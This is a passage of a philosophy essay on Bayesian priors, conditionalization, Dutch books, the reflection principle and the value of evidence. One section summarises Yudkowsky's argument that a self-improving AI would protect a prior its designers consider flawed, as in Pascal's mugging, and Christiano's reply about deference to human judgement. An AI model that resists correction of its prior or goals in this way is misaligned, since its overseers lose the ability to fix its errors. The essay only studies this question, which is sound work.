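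In *Rational Credence and the Value of Truth* (2007), Allan Gibbard also doubts that a pure concern for truth leads to strictly proper rules, and looks instead to the value of credences as guides to action. Someone who will act on a credence has a reason to keep their current one, since they expect it to guide them best. Levinstein reaches the same conclusion through Schervish's theorem. Every weighting of practical choices yields a proper rule, so none yields plain distance as a score. The agent that replaced 0.3 with 0 to reduce its expected distance from the truth would refuse insurance at every price, an expected loss of 0.045 when judged by 0.3. If it plans to keep insuring itself as though rain had a chance of 0.3, it hasn't changed its prior in the sense that matters for decisions.

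This practical argument seems stronger here because it derives self-endorsement from the way the agent already makes decisions. But it depends on holding the agent's utilities fixed, and it doesn't account for the value someone may place on accurate beliefs that will never influence a choice.

### Immodest methods and what they prove

The philosopher David Lewis raised the problem of self-assessment in his 1971 paper *Immodest Inductive Methods*. He considers someone looking for a method to trust, where a method, like an ur-prior, specifies how strongly to believe each hypothesis on any given evidence. This person wants the most accurate method but needs a method to estimate accuracy. Lewis compares them to a shopper who finds that every consumer magazine has published a ranking of consumer magazines.

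Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals. A method without this property estimates that some rival is more accurate, so anyone who trusts it and wants to be accurate should switch to that rival. Lewis therefore considers immodesty necessary for an adequate method. He doesn't consider it sufficient, because it is "too easy to come by". In an example he borrows from the philosopher Stephen Barker, a fortune-teller looks into a crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, sees the answer "Yes", and concludes that it is.

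For one family of methods, the requirement of immodesty, that a method rate itself at least as accurate as its rivals, turned out to be too strict. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap defined methods that add λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the possible kinds, to the actual sample. With two kinds of day, λ = 2 and a single rainy day observed, the credence in rain tomorrow is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3. Lewis scored these methods with a measure Carnap had used, based on the mean squared error of their estimates from small samples, and proved that exactly one is immodest on any given sample. If the sample is empty or contains only one kind, that method has λ = 0, which makes a person certain of rain tomorrow after one rainy day. Lewis considered this certainty plainly unreasonable and preferred to blame the accuracy measure.

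If we instead apply a strictly proper scoring rule to the credences that each method gives on the current evidence, every coherent method is immodest. The agent with credence 0.3 calculates that adopting 0.6 would raise its expected penalty by 0.045, and the agent with credence 0.6 calculates the same increase for adopting 0.3. The agent with credence 0.05 in a town where it rains on six days in ten is also immodest. It calculates that adopting the correct credence of 0.6 would raise its expected penalty by 0.55²/2, or about 0.15. A counterinductive agent, which expects dry weather more strongly after rain, is immodest too.

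Passing this test is therefore no evidence that a prior is good. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and every coherent prior, good or bad, is certain to pass.

The comparison does expose incoherent credences. Suppose someone has credence 0.3 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and their penalty is the sum of the squared distances between these credences and the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). The penalty is 0.74 if it rains and 0.34 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.4 and 0.6 would have lower penalties, 0.72 and 0.32. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, under any continuous and strictly proper measure, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty whatever happens, while no coherent set has such an alternative.

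If an agent calculates that some other prior q would serve it better than its current prior p, then its credences are incoherent, it has made a mistake, or, more interestingly, the proposal to adopt q violates one of the assumptions behind the proof.

### Better than each rival, or simply the best

Demski (2021) explains in *Reflective Bayesianism* that a Bayesian need not consider their own prior the best there is. An agent shouldn't consider any single rival that it has written out in full better than its own prior, but this doesn't imply that no better prior exists. Demski calls the belief that one's own prior is the best "multiverse frequentism", because someone who held it would be treating their prior as the actual frequencies of the different possible universes.

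The agent with credence 0.3 in rain is certain that some other credence would serve it better today, because a credence of 1 would do better if it rains and a credence of 0 would do better if it stays dry. But it expects to lose 0.245 by moving to 1 and 0.045 by moving to 0, so it stays at 0.3.

The agent can even think that a particular rival prior will probably do better than its own. A credence of 0.29 in rain does better than 0.3 if it stays dry, which the agent considers 70% likely. But by switching to 0.29, the agent would gain only 0.00295 if it stays dry and lose 0.00705 if it rains. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, the gain is 0.002065 and the loss is 0.002115, so the agent expects to lose slightly by switching.

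An agent can also doubt its prior without knowing which way to revise it. Demski points out that people can believe they are miscalibrated, meaning that the things they call 80% likely don't happen 80% of the time, without believing that they err in a particular direction. In Carr's example, Jane has credence 0.5 in a hypothesis and then learns that her tea almost certainly contained a drug that makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence. She can't detect the drug's effects, and has no more reason to think her credence is too high than too low. She should doubt that 0.5 is the rational credence, but that gives her no reason to adopt 0.3 or 0.7 instead. Judged by 0.5, either would cost her 0.02 in the insurance example.

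Doubts of this kind can justify looking for a better source. Demski's example of a rival worth adopting is a program that factors numbers the agent can't. The agent can describe such a program, but it doesn't know in advance which probabilities it would adopt.

### Priors that would not correct themselves

If every coherent prior endorses itself by this calculation, an agent can't rely on self-examination to discover that its prior is bad. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied this to machines that can redesign themselves. His *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (2016) uses the title phrase for any feature of an AI that could take several values, each of which the AI would preserve if it had that value. The standard example is a utility function. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because by his present values the result would be terrible, and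 an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would refuse to have that goal changed.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI would by default want to keep its prior. A self-improving AI with a mistaken belief about gravity would probably correct it as it learned more physics, but it might keep a flaw in its prior however capable it became. An example is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates a decision. Suppose a stranger claims that a payment of five dollars will save 10³⁰ lives, and the AI's prior gives the claim a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The AI expects to save 10¹⁰ lives by paying. If it considers building a successor that would dismiss such claims, it calculates that the successor would let 10¹⁰ people die in expectation, so it has a reason to protect the prior that its designers regard as flawed.

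The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky, agreed that such features wouldn't fix themselves but questioned whether designers have to get them right in advance. They could instead build an AI that is motivated to defer to human judgement, including the judgements humans would reach after reflection. It would treat its first prior as provisional and replace it with whatever prior people would endorse. Christiano considered this more promising because designers already need techniques for making an AI defer to human values, which should also work for priors.

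The proposal is compatible with the two-line proof because one of the proof's assumptions doesn't hold for it. The AI might value having the prior that humans endorse, so that the prior matters for more than the acts it leads to. Or it might treat human judgement as a source of information, in which case it is adopting a prior that it knows only by description. Either way, it has to use its provisional prior to work out what humans would endorse.

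Yudkowsky addressed this last step in a reply in the comments on Arbital, the site that published the entry. He argued that an AI learning to predict human judgements might settle on a simple theory of ethics that matches everything people approved during training but goes wrong on a case like Pascal's mugging that nobody had thought to include. The AI might then do irreparable harm before anyone noticed. Christiano had already written that problems like Pascal's mugging don't seem to arise for the kind of AI he had in mind, which chooses each action by predicting what its overseers would approve. He responded to Yudkowsky that his case didn't depend on superintelligence and that he was just as confident about existing machine-learning systems. They disagree partly about whether the provisional prior would be good enough to predict human judgement in unfamiliar cases, and the AI's high rating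 of that prior doesn't help settle the question.

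## Planning to change the prior later, with or without new evidence

So far the agent has been deciding whether to replace p with q immediately. It might instead keep p for now and plan to change it later, perhaps only if it sees certain evidence. Suppose the agent is about to draw one ball from an urn. It is either urn A, in which 70% of the balls are red, or urn B, in which 30% are red. The other balls are black. The agent has credence 0.5 in each urn. If the ball is red, conditioning will raise its credence in A to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7.

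This agent plans instead to replace its prior credence in A with 0.2 if the ball is red, then condition the new prior on the draw. Its credence in A will then be 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37, so it will accept a bet that wins 1 if the urn is B and loses 1 if it is A, with an expected gain of 0.26. Before the draw, however, the agent expects a red ball to come from urn B only 30% of the time, so the bet has an expected value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 if the ball is red. An agent that planned to condition its original prior would bet on A after a red ball and expect to gain 0.4.

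The two-line proof that no proposed prior can beat p extends to plans like this one. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out a version by the philosopher P. M. Brown. A plan assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. Judged by p, choosing act a after observation E contributes

Σ p(w) · U(a, w), summed over the worlds w in which E occurs,

to the expected utility of the whole plan. An agent that conditions on E weights the same worlds by p(w)/p(E) and picks the act with the highest expected utility. Dividing every weight by p(E) doesn't change which act is best, so this act also makes the largest contribution to the plan. The same is true of every other observation, so no plan has a higher expected utility than the plan to condition.

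The proof assumes that the possible observations form a partition, so the agent will learn exactly one of them. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, discusses a case that breaks this assumption. You are about to meet someone who is either an old friend or a stranger who looks like the friend. You will know if it is the friend, but you won't be able to tell if it is the stranger. If you start with a credence of 0.5 in each, conditioning on what you learn would raise your credence in "friend" to 1 if it is the friend and leave it at 0.5 if it is the stranger, so you would expect it to average 0.75. You would do better by planning to conclude "stranger" whenever you were unsure, if you could reliably notice that you were unsure. Huttegger doubts that such cases are genuine learning, partly because people could exploit them to become more confident of whatever they liked.

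### Betting against the plan

In the 1970s Paul Teller published an argument by David Lewis that an agent with a plan like this can be sure to lose money. It describes a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent considers fair one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Here is how a bookmaker who knows the agent's plan could construct one:

1. Before the draw, the bookmaker sells the agent a ticket for 0.70. It pays 1 if the urn is A, and the bookmaker will refund the price if the ball is black. The agent considers this fair because its credence in A given a red ball is 0.7.
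2. The bookmaker also offers a side bet, on which the agent wins 0.165 if the ball is red and loses 0.165 if it is black. This is fair too, because the agent has credence 0.5 in red.
3. If the ball is red, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 0.37, which the agent now considers its fair price.

If the ball is red, the agent loses 0.33 on the ticket and wins 0.165 on the side bet. If the ball is black, the agent gets its refund and loses the side bet. Either way, the agent is 0.165 worse off. The bookmaker would take the other side of every bet against an agent that planned to end up above 0.7.

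The argument assumes that the agent values money linearly and accepts each fair bet without considering what it will do later. An agent that thought ahead could refuse the first ticket. The argument also assumes a partition. Finally, it assumes that the bookmaker knows the plan, so it doesn't apply to a change nobody could foresee. If the agent unexpectedly moved to 0.9 after a red ball, the bookmaker would have to pay 0.90 to buy the ticket back, and the agent would make a profit of 0.365. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, say that the betting argument has well-known flaws.

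If the agent plans to change its prior without any evidence, the bookmaker can exploit it even more easily. Suppose it has credence 0.5 in A tonight and plans to wake up with 0.2. It will pay 0.50 tonight for a ticket that pays 1 if the urn is A, and sell it tomorrow for 0.20. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, uses a book of this kind and defends the premise that an ideally rational agent concerned only with its wealth wouldn't "knowingly and avoidably" make trades guaranteed to reduce it. The premise doesn't cover an agent that doesn't know it will change its mind, because that agent isn't making such trades knowingly.

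### Accuracy and consistency

The accuracy argument for conditioning doesn't involve a bookmaker. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) compare updating rules by how accurate an agent can expect them to make its credences. They prove that, under certain assumptions, conditioning is the only rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility. In the urn example, the expected Brier score after a red ball, calculated with p, is 0.21 if the agent conditions and 0.32 if it moves to 0.37 (lower is better). The argument requires a partition, a strictly proper measure of accuracy, and credences that don't influence the facts they are about.

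The argument also evaluates plans before the evidence arrives. Once the agent has credence 0.37 in A, it expects 0.37 to be more accurate than 0.7 under every strictly proper measure of accuracy. The argument therefore gives the agent a reason to plan to condition, but no separate reason to carry out the plan. It is also no objection to an agent that never made a plan.

In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018), Briggs and Pettigrew score a prior and a plan together. If the plan isn't to condition that prior on the evidence, some other pair is more accurate in total however things turn out. This addresses the objection that a plan with lower expected accuracy might still turn out well. The table below gives an example. It adds up the squared distances from the truth for the prior credences in "A and red" and "B and red" and, if the ball is red, for the credence in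 A after the draw. The two agents agree about black balls.

| | prior 0.35 and 0.15, then 0.37 | prior 0.27 and 0.23, then 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| urn A, red ball | 0.842 | 0.797 |
| urn B, red ball | 0.982 | 0.957 |
| black ball | 0.145 | 0.126 |

The second agent conditions, since 0.27/0.50 = 0.54, and its penalty is lower in every row. But it has a different prior as well as a different plan, so the comparison shows only that the first agent's prior and plan are inconsistent with each other, not which of them it should change.

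Economists approach the same question through preferences. Kovach's *Conservative Updating* (2021) states two conditions. Dynamic consistency requires that if an agent would rather have f than g if E happens, it prefers f to g after learning E. Consequentialism requires that, after learning E, the agent is indifferent between acts that differ only where E is false. Paolo Ghirardato proved in 2002 that an agent that maximizes expected utility before and after learning E meets both conditions exactly when it updates by conditioning. The agent with the urn violates dynamic consistency because, before the draw, it would rather bet on A than on B if the ball is red, but after seeing a red ball it prefers to bet on B.

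Kovach weakens dynamic consistency to describe people who respond too little to evidence, so that their new credence falls between their prior and the result of conditioning. After seeing a red ball, such a person would have a credence in A between 0.5 and 0.7. The agent that ends up at 0.37 has lowered its credence when the evidence supported raising it, so it violates even the weaker condition.

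Ghirardato's theorem does apply to unplanned changes, because it is about the agent's actual preferences before and after. But it shows only that an agent of this kind is consistent if and only if it updates by conditioning. An agent that now thinks 0.2 was the better prior can accept that it has been inconsistent and ask why it should defer to its earlier preferences.

### Changing an ur-prior when nothing has happened

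Suppose the agent doesn't draw a ball, but its credence in A drops from 0.5 to 0.2 without its having planned the change. Whether it has broken the rule of ur-prior conditioning depends on which kind of ur-prior the rule uses. If the rule uses the agent's initial credences, the agent should return to 0.5. If it uses the agent's present evidential standards and those have changed, the agent should have a credence of 0.2. Meacham also describes a version in which the ur-prior is any single function that yields all the agent's credences over time. No function can yield both 0.5 and 0.2 on the same evidence, so the agent has broken that version and can't repair the violation.

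Meacham notes that the version based on evidential standards includes no rule for when an agent should change those standards. One possible response is that no norms govern such changes. Another is that further norms govern them, and a complete theory would have to include those norms.

In *Don't Stop Believing*, Carr argues that an agent should change its beliefs only by updating on new evidence. Carr imagines someone whose beliefs change at random every minute but are coherent at each instant. When asked where she is from, she says Orlando, a minute later Paris, and then Guelph. Carr thinks she is plainly doing worse than someone with stable beliefs, whether or not we call her irrational. Critics reply that rationality depends only on what is accessible to a person now, and that this woman is doing the best she can with what she has. Carr compares her to someone who believes contradictions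 because of a drug, who is also doing their best but isn't ideally rational. The example is persuasive about random changes, but it less clearly counts against a single change that an agent has thought through.

In *Continuing on* (2015), Michael Titelbaum suggests a different explanation of what goes wrong, which is that changing beliefs without new evidence undermines reasoning that takes time. Suppose the agent is calculating the probability of a red ball. It calculates 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for urn A, then its credence in A drops to 0.2, and it calculates 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for urn B. It adds these to get 0.59, although the answer is 0.5 under the old prior and 0.38 under the new one. This is a good reason not to change priors in the middle of a calculation, but an agent that started again with the new prior would avoid the problem.

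In Miriam Schoenfield's account, as Meacham describes it, an agent's standards are the rules for forming beliefs that it considers most conducive to truth. An agent that abandoned them would be adopting rules it considers less reliable, so it has a reason to keep its standards for as long as it holds that opinion of them. If its opinion changes along with its standards, the same reasoning favours the new standards.

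Brian Hedden denies that an agent's past credences constrain its present ones. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* reports his example of a teletransporter that destroys a traveller in New York and creates one duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. It seems we can work out what the duplicates should believe without knowing which of them, if either, is the traveller. Hedden holds that there is a single rational ur-prior, and that everyone should condition it on their present evidence at every moment. If that prior gives 0.5 to urn A, then moving to 0.2 is a mistake because 0.2 is wrong, and an agent that started with 0.2 should move to 0.5 immediately, with no new evidence.

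*Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* objects that Hedden's rule can leave an agent with contradictory evidence. It may seem to someone that E, and a moment later that not-E, while they remember the first impression. Their total evidence then includes both, and no prior can be conditioned on a contradiction. The paper also considers a rule that Meacham devised but doesn't endorse, on which an agent averages what it *believes* its previous credences recommend. Under this rule, an agent that remembers having credence 0.5 should return to it, but one that wrongly remembers having 0.2 should keep its current credence. The paper concludes that the rule is too unlike conditioning to replace it.

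Conditioning an ur-prior on present evidence can require a change of belief when nothing relevant has happened. If the agent sees a red ball and later forgets the draw, the rule returns its credence in A from 0.7 to 0.5. Many philosophers consider this an advantage over ordinary conditioning, which would keep the credence at 0.7. Schwarz considers a case in which you build a machine that makes a perfect copy of your kitchen with you sitting at the table. You knew beforehand that you were the original and what the machine would do. Afterwards, on many views of evidence, your present evidence fits the original and the copy equally well, so the rule would make you unsure which you are. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident that you are the original, because becoming unsure would predictably make your beliefs less accurate and expose you to a Dutch book. He leaves open whether there are exceptions,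 such as agents that acquire new concepts or change their epistemic perspective.

### Levi on revising a commitment

Isaac Levi treated an agent's way of responding to evidence as a commitment that the agent may revise for good reason. Conditioning describes what the agent should do while it keeps that commitment. To illustrate a complaint that Levi made in 1980, Meacham describes two theories that fit all the evidence equally well. The first is simpler, and the second unifies more phenomena. Suppose a scientist gives the first theory a credence of 0.6 and the second 0.4, then decides that unification matters more than she had thought and reverses the figures. She has learned nothing new about the phenomena, so conditioning forbids the change, even though the change doesn't seem unreasonable.

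The scientist's good reason for changing her commitment could be an argument about unification that she hadn't appreciated. It can't be that the new commitment has higher expected accuracy by the old commitment's measure, because no specified alternative does. If an argument about unification persuades her, she resembles someone who is still working out what their prior should be, like Binmore's Alice with her conflicting snap judgements. Unlike Alice's, though, the scientist's judgements may have been coherent.

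Levi's permission is hardest to defend when the change is predictable. If the scientist knows tonight that a colleague will persuade her tomorrow, she will pay 0.60 tonight for a ticket on the first theory and sell it tomorrow for 0.40. If she trusts the judgement she will make tomorrow, the reflection principle requires her to adopt a probability of 0.4 now. The betting argument therefore counts only against revisions she can foresee.

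### Switching between permitted priors

Titelbaum and Kopec defend permissivism, the view that two rational people can have the same evidence and different beliefs. Roger White has objected that a permissivist couldn't criticize someone for ignoring evidence. Suppose, in the urn example, that my credence of 0.5 in A and your credence of 0.3 are both rational. We see a red ball, which raises my credence to 0.7 and yours to 0.21/0.42 = 0.5. White asks why I shouldn't stay at 0.5, since I would have ended up there if I had started with your prior, which was just as permissible as mine.

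Titelbaum and Kopec reply that each person's prior commits them to a particular sequence of credences. If my credence stays at 0.5, I have either ignored the red ball or replaced my prior with yours. Several priors can be permissible, but given their own prior, each person has only one permissible response to the evidence. Titelbaum and Kopec acknowledge that other philosophers have asked what makes such a commitment binding over time.

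The earlier arguments give a partial answer. I can't coherently *plan* to stay at 0.5 after a red ball while I hold my present prior, because a bookmaker could sell me a ticket for 0.70 and buy it back for 0.50. Even if I grant that your prior is rational, I still expect to do better by using my own. But if I have already switched without planning to, those arguments give me no reason to switch back. By my new prior, 0.5 is the right credence, and the new prior is permissible by hypothesis.

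White also imagines a student who knows that MIT would teach them standards on which their evidence supports a claim, and that Berkeley would teach them standards on which it supports the denial. If both sets of standards are rational, why not toss a coin and adopt one now? Suppose the agent tosses a coin instead of drawing a ball, and plans to have credence 0.7 in A if it lands heads and 0.3 if it lands tails. The agent will then be offered the same insurance as in the rain example, this time against a loss of 1 if the urn is A. If it keeps credence 0.5, its expected cost is 0.375. Drawing a ball and conditioning would reduce this to 0.355, while following the coin would increase it to 0.395. Both plans lead to the same two possible credences with the same probabilities, but only the ball provides evidence about the urn.

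### When a revision looks like an update

Someone who sees only the agent's credences may be unable to tell whether it has revised its prior or updated on evidence. If the agent's credence in A falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the odds on A fall from 1:1 to 1:4. The agent may have changed its prior, or it may have conditioned on any event four times as likely under urn B as under urn A.

Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that this kind of redescription is nearly always possible. Huttegger calls their result superconditioning. A shift from P to P′ can be represented as conditioning on some event, in a possibly larger space of events, if and only if there is a number k such that

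P′(w) ≤ k · P(w) for every possibility w.

With finitely many possibilities, this rules out only shifts that give a positive probability to something that had none. In the urn example, the probability of B rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so k must be at least 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. An event that is certain under B and has probability 0.25 under A would produce this shift. Its overall probability is 0.625, and conditioning on it lowers the credence in A to 0.125/0.625 = 0.2.

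Huttegger extends the theorem to the whole set of credences an agent might end up with. A shift to one of several possible posteriors can be represented as conditioning on a partition if and only if the prior is a weighted average of those posteriors. This condition generalizes the reflection principle. The agent that plans to swap its prior after a red ball violates the condition, because its credence in A will be 0.37 after a red ball and 0.3 after a black one, and no weighted average of these is 0.5. An agent that plans to have a credence of 0.2 tomorrow whatever happens also violates it. An onlooker who sees the move to 0.2 can represent it as conditioning unless they also know what the agent would have believed if things had gone differently.

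The coin-tossing agent passes, since 0.5 is the average of 0.7 and 0.3. But its shift can't be represented as an update if the onlooker also considers the agent's credences about the coin. Before the toss, the agent has a credence of 0.25 in "A and heads". Heads has probability 0.5 and would move the agent's credence in A to 0.7, so if the agent were conditioning on heads, its prior credence in "A and heads" would have to be 0.35. Whether a shift can be represented as an update therefore depends on which of the agent's credences the onlooker considers.

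A similar test shows whether credences at different times could come from one ur-prior. Suppose an agent's possible credences in A are 0.6 and 0.7 on Monday, and 0.2 and 0.3 on Tuesday. Whatever it learned on either day, the agent would accept a bet on A at even odds on Monday and reject it on Tuesday. Huttegger shows that no common prior can produce such a complete reversal. If one of the possible credences on Tuesday were 0.65 instead, a common prior would exist, though the agent might never have had it.

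Economists have recently asked which agents can be represented as Bayesian if the agent may be wrong about how its evidence arises. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, report a 2025 result by Pooya Molavi. An observer who knows the prior and how often each posterior occurs can represent the agent as Bayesian if and only if the average posterior gives no probability to anything the prior rules out. Even the agent that ends up at 0.37 or 0.3 meets this condition. It could be a Bayesian that expects a third signal, favouring urn A, which never appears.

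Noor and Yang think a representation should also offer a plausible account of why the agent has the wrong model. In their representation, the agent doesn't completely trust its source, so it updates using a mixture of the official probabilities of a signal, with weight τ, and some other probabilities, with weight 1 − τ. Suppose an assistant reports the colour of the ball, and the agent sets τ at 0.5. It thinks an unreliable assistant would never say "red" if the urn were A but would say it 90% of the time if it were B. The probability of hearing "red" is then 0.35 under A and 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.6 under B, so hearing "red" lowers its credence in A from 0.5 to 0.37. An agent that replaced its prior with 0.2 and trusted the assistant would reach the same credence.

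More evidence could tell these two agents apart. If the official probabilities of the report "red" were ten times smaller, 0.07 under A and 0.03 under B, the agent that swapped its prior would still have a credence of 0.37 in A, because only the ratio matters to it. The distrustful agent's credence in A would fall to 0.07, because such a rare report would make it suspect the assistant. Noor and Yang prove that, with four or more states, dropping the requirement that only the ratio matters while keeping the other properties of Bayesian updating leads to exactly their model of partial trust.

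A representation can also identify the wrong evidence. *Subjective inference* (Mackenzie 2025) describes a gambler whose credence that a champion archer will hit the bullseye falls from 0.77 to 0.25 when the gambler sees that the archer is drunk. The prior gave a 0.2 chance to drunkenness, with a 0.25 chance of a bullseye if drunk and 0.9 if sober, so the gambler has conditioned correctly. Conditioning on a fact about where the arrow lands would not produce this change, since the gambler still considers every part of the target possible. But an onlooker who saw only which bets the gambler now favoured at the old prices could wrongly represent the change as conditioning on a miss.

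Huttegger therefore says that having such a representation is at most necessary for rational learning. The events in the larger space may be mathematical artefacts. In one of Huttegger's examples, an agent will end up in one of two belief states, and in each it will be 90% confident that it is in the other. If its prior is an average of the two, the theorem still lets us represent the shift as conditioning, even though the agent will be badly wrong about its own beliefs in either state.

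The move from 0.5 to 0.2 is an update only if the agent responded to something that its prior already treated as four times likelier under urn B. The agent needn't be able to say what that was. For example, it may have unconsciously noticed a scratch on the urn, and would have kept its credence at 0.5 or raised it if the scratch hadn't been there. If it would have moved to 0.2 with or without the scratch, it has revised its prior.

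## Adopting the probabilities of a better-informed source

An agent can expect to gain by adopting the credences of someone who knows more than it does, provided it doesn't yet know what those credences are. It can't expect to gain by adopting another prior that it already knows in full.

Suppose the agent in the umbrella example has credence 0.3 in rain, and its friend Bob has spent the morning studying weather charts. The agent thinks there is a 25% chance that Bob's credence in rain is 0.9 and a 75% chance that it is 0.1, and it trusts him either way. Carrying the umbrella costs 4 and a soaking costs 10. If Bob's credence is 0.9, an agent that acts on it carries the umbrella and loses 4. If Bob's credence is 0.1, the agent leaves the umbrella at home, with an expected loss of 1. Acting on Bob's credence, whatever it turns out to be, therefore has an expected loss of

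0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75,

while acting on 0.3 has an expected loss of 3.

Neither of Bob's possible credences would improve on 0.3 if the number didn't come from Bob. Adopting 0.9 would raise the expected loss from 3 to 4, and adopting 0.1 would leave it at 3. In the insurance example, where the agent doesn't know what price it will face, adopting either number would raise the expected cost, by 0.18 for 0.9 and by 0.02 for 0.1.

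The gain comes from the connection between Bob's credence and the weather, which the agent's prior already contains:

| | Bob's credence is 0.9 | Bob's credence is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| no rain | 0.025 | 0.675 |

Like the coin toss that the agent with the urn considered, a spinner that produced the same two numbers with the same frequencies would have no such connection. Acting on the spinner's numbers would have an expected loss of 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.25.

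The insurance example also shows how much Bob's opinion is worth. An agent that acts on its own credence p has an expected cost of p − p²/2. If it acts on Bob's credence instead, the expected square of his credence replaces p², so the expected cost falls by half the variance of his credence. Here the variance is 0.12, so the expected cost falls from 0.255 to 0.195. If the agent had already taken Bob's opinion into account, the variance would be zero and the agent would gain nothing by asking him.

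### The reflection principle

The agent's trust in Bob is visible in the table. Given that his credence is 0.9, the agent's credence in rain is 0.225/0.25 = 0.9, and given that his credence is 0.1, it is 0.075/0.75 = 0.1. In general, an agent that trusts a source in this way satisfies

p(A given that the source's credence in A is x) = x.

This condition is the reflection principle, which the statistician Michael Goldstein and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen developed in the 1980s for the case where the source is the agent's later self. Philosophers call any source that meets it an expert for that agent.

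*In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger 2013) distinguishes this principle from two weaker ones. Goldstein's condition requires only that the agent's present credence equal the average of the credences it might come to have, weighted by how likely it considers each. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (Fuchs and Schack 2011) shows that the full principle implies this condition. The weakest principle requires only that the present credence lie between the lowest and highest possible later credences. The spinner example meets both weaker conditions, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. It fails the full principle because the agent's credence in rain is still 0.3 when the spinner lands on 0.9.

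Van Fraassen first defended the principle with a betting argument, the kind a bookmaker could use against the agent with the urn. He later stopped using it as a basis for discussion because it relied on a model of decisions that might be too simple. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), he considers a weather forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain on the six o'clock news and updates the forecast overnight. Suppose that, under the forecaster's own procedures, any data that might arrive would bring the figure below 20% by eight the next morning. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella would rather wait for the morning forecast, and normally treats the evening one as the best available estimate of it. This forecaster's evening figure can't be the best estimate because it is certain to be higher than the morning one, so the forecaster should fix the procedures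 even if no one is betting.

### Why free information never looks harmful

The agent's wish to hear from Bob before deciding is an instance of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. If information is free, an agent that will use it properly never expects to do worse by getting it before it chooses. Here are the contributions to the agent's expected loss from each act and each thing it might learn about Bob:

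| | Bob's credence is 0.9 | Bob's credence is 0.1 | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry the umbrella | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| leave it at home | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |

An agent that decides now has to pick one row, and the lowest total it can get is 3. An agent that waits can pick the smaller number in each column, for a total of 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. Picking the smallest number in every column can never give a larger total than the best row. The two totals are equal only if one act is best whatever the agent learns. For example, if Bob's credence could only be 0.2 or 0.35, the agent would leave the umbrella at home either way, and asking him would not change its expected loss.

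Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a neglected forerunner of Good's argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, states the assumptions behind the proof. Getting the information must not change the situation. This assumption fails in a film in which Lou Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. The agent must also be certain that it will condition on what it learns and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in the brain to make them condition on the opposite of whatever they observe, and a compulsive loser who conditions correctly and then picks the worst option. If the agent in the umbrella example expected to have either problem after hearing from Bob, it would expect to leave the umbrella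 at home when his credence was 0.9 and carry it when his credence was 0.1. Its expected loss would be 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.25, compared with 3 if it didn't listen, so it should refuse to listen.

The theorem also depends on the decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor offers a look inside the closed box before the choice, and her predictions are just as reliable for people who accept. An evidential decision theorist would decline, because they would take both boxes whatever they saw, so accepting would be evidence that the closed box was empty. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false".

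Within its limits, though, the result covers more than observations that the agent can describe in advance. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends it to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of the sky that makes the agent more confident that it is dark without making it certain. Skyrms drops every assumption about what causes the change in credence. The smallest expected loss available to an agent with credence x in rain is 10x up to x = 0.4 and stays at 4 after that. Because this graph bends only downward, its average height over several credences is never more than its height at the average credence. In this example, the average height is 1.75, and the height at the average credence of 0.3 is 3. The argument assumes only the reflection principle, so it applies even if the agent's credence will change just through thinking.

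### When the later credence is worse

The reflection principle has obvious exceptions, which Briggs sorts into types in *Distorted Reflection* (2009). David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is sure they will take it tonight should not be 99% confident now that they can fly. William Talbott's example is a diner eating spaghetti who knows they will eventually forget this meal and remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten. The principle would require the diner to have only 0.1 credence that they are eating spaghetti.

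In Patrick Maher's example, your later self is too trusting. You are 90% confident that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he is eloquent enough to convince you that he does. If he reports heads, you will become certain of heads. But your present credence in heads, given that report, should be only 0.95, which is the 0.9 probability that he knows plus the 0.05 probability that he is guessing and happens to be right.

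Briggs repairs the principle by requiring an agent to defer to its later self only if it is certain that it will condition on its evidence and that this evidence will be true. With some idealizing assumptions, including that the possible bodies of evidence form a partition, this restricted principle follows from the rules of probability. Suppose two possible observations would each lead the agent to a credence of 0.6 in rain. If it learns only that its later credence will be 0.6, it knows that it will make one of these observations. Its credence in rain is 0.6 given either observation, so it is also 0.6 given that it will make one or the other.

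Few agents can be certain that they will never slip, so Briggs adds a version with a correction:

p(A given that the later credence in A is r) = r − D,

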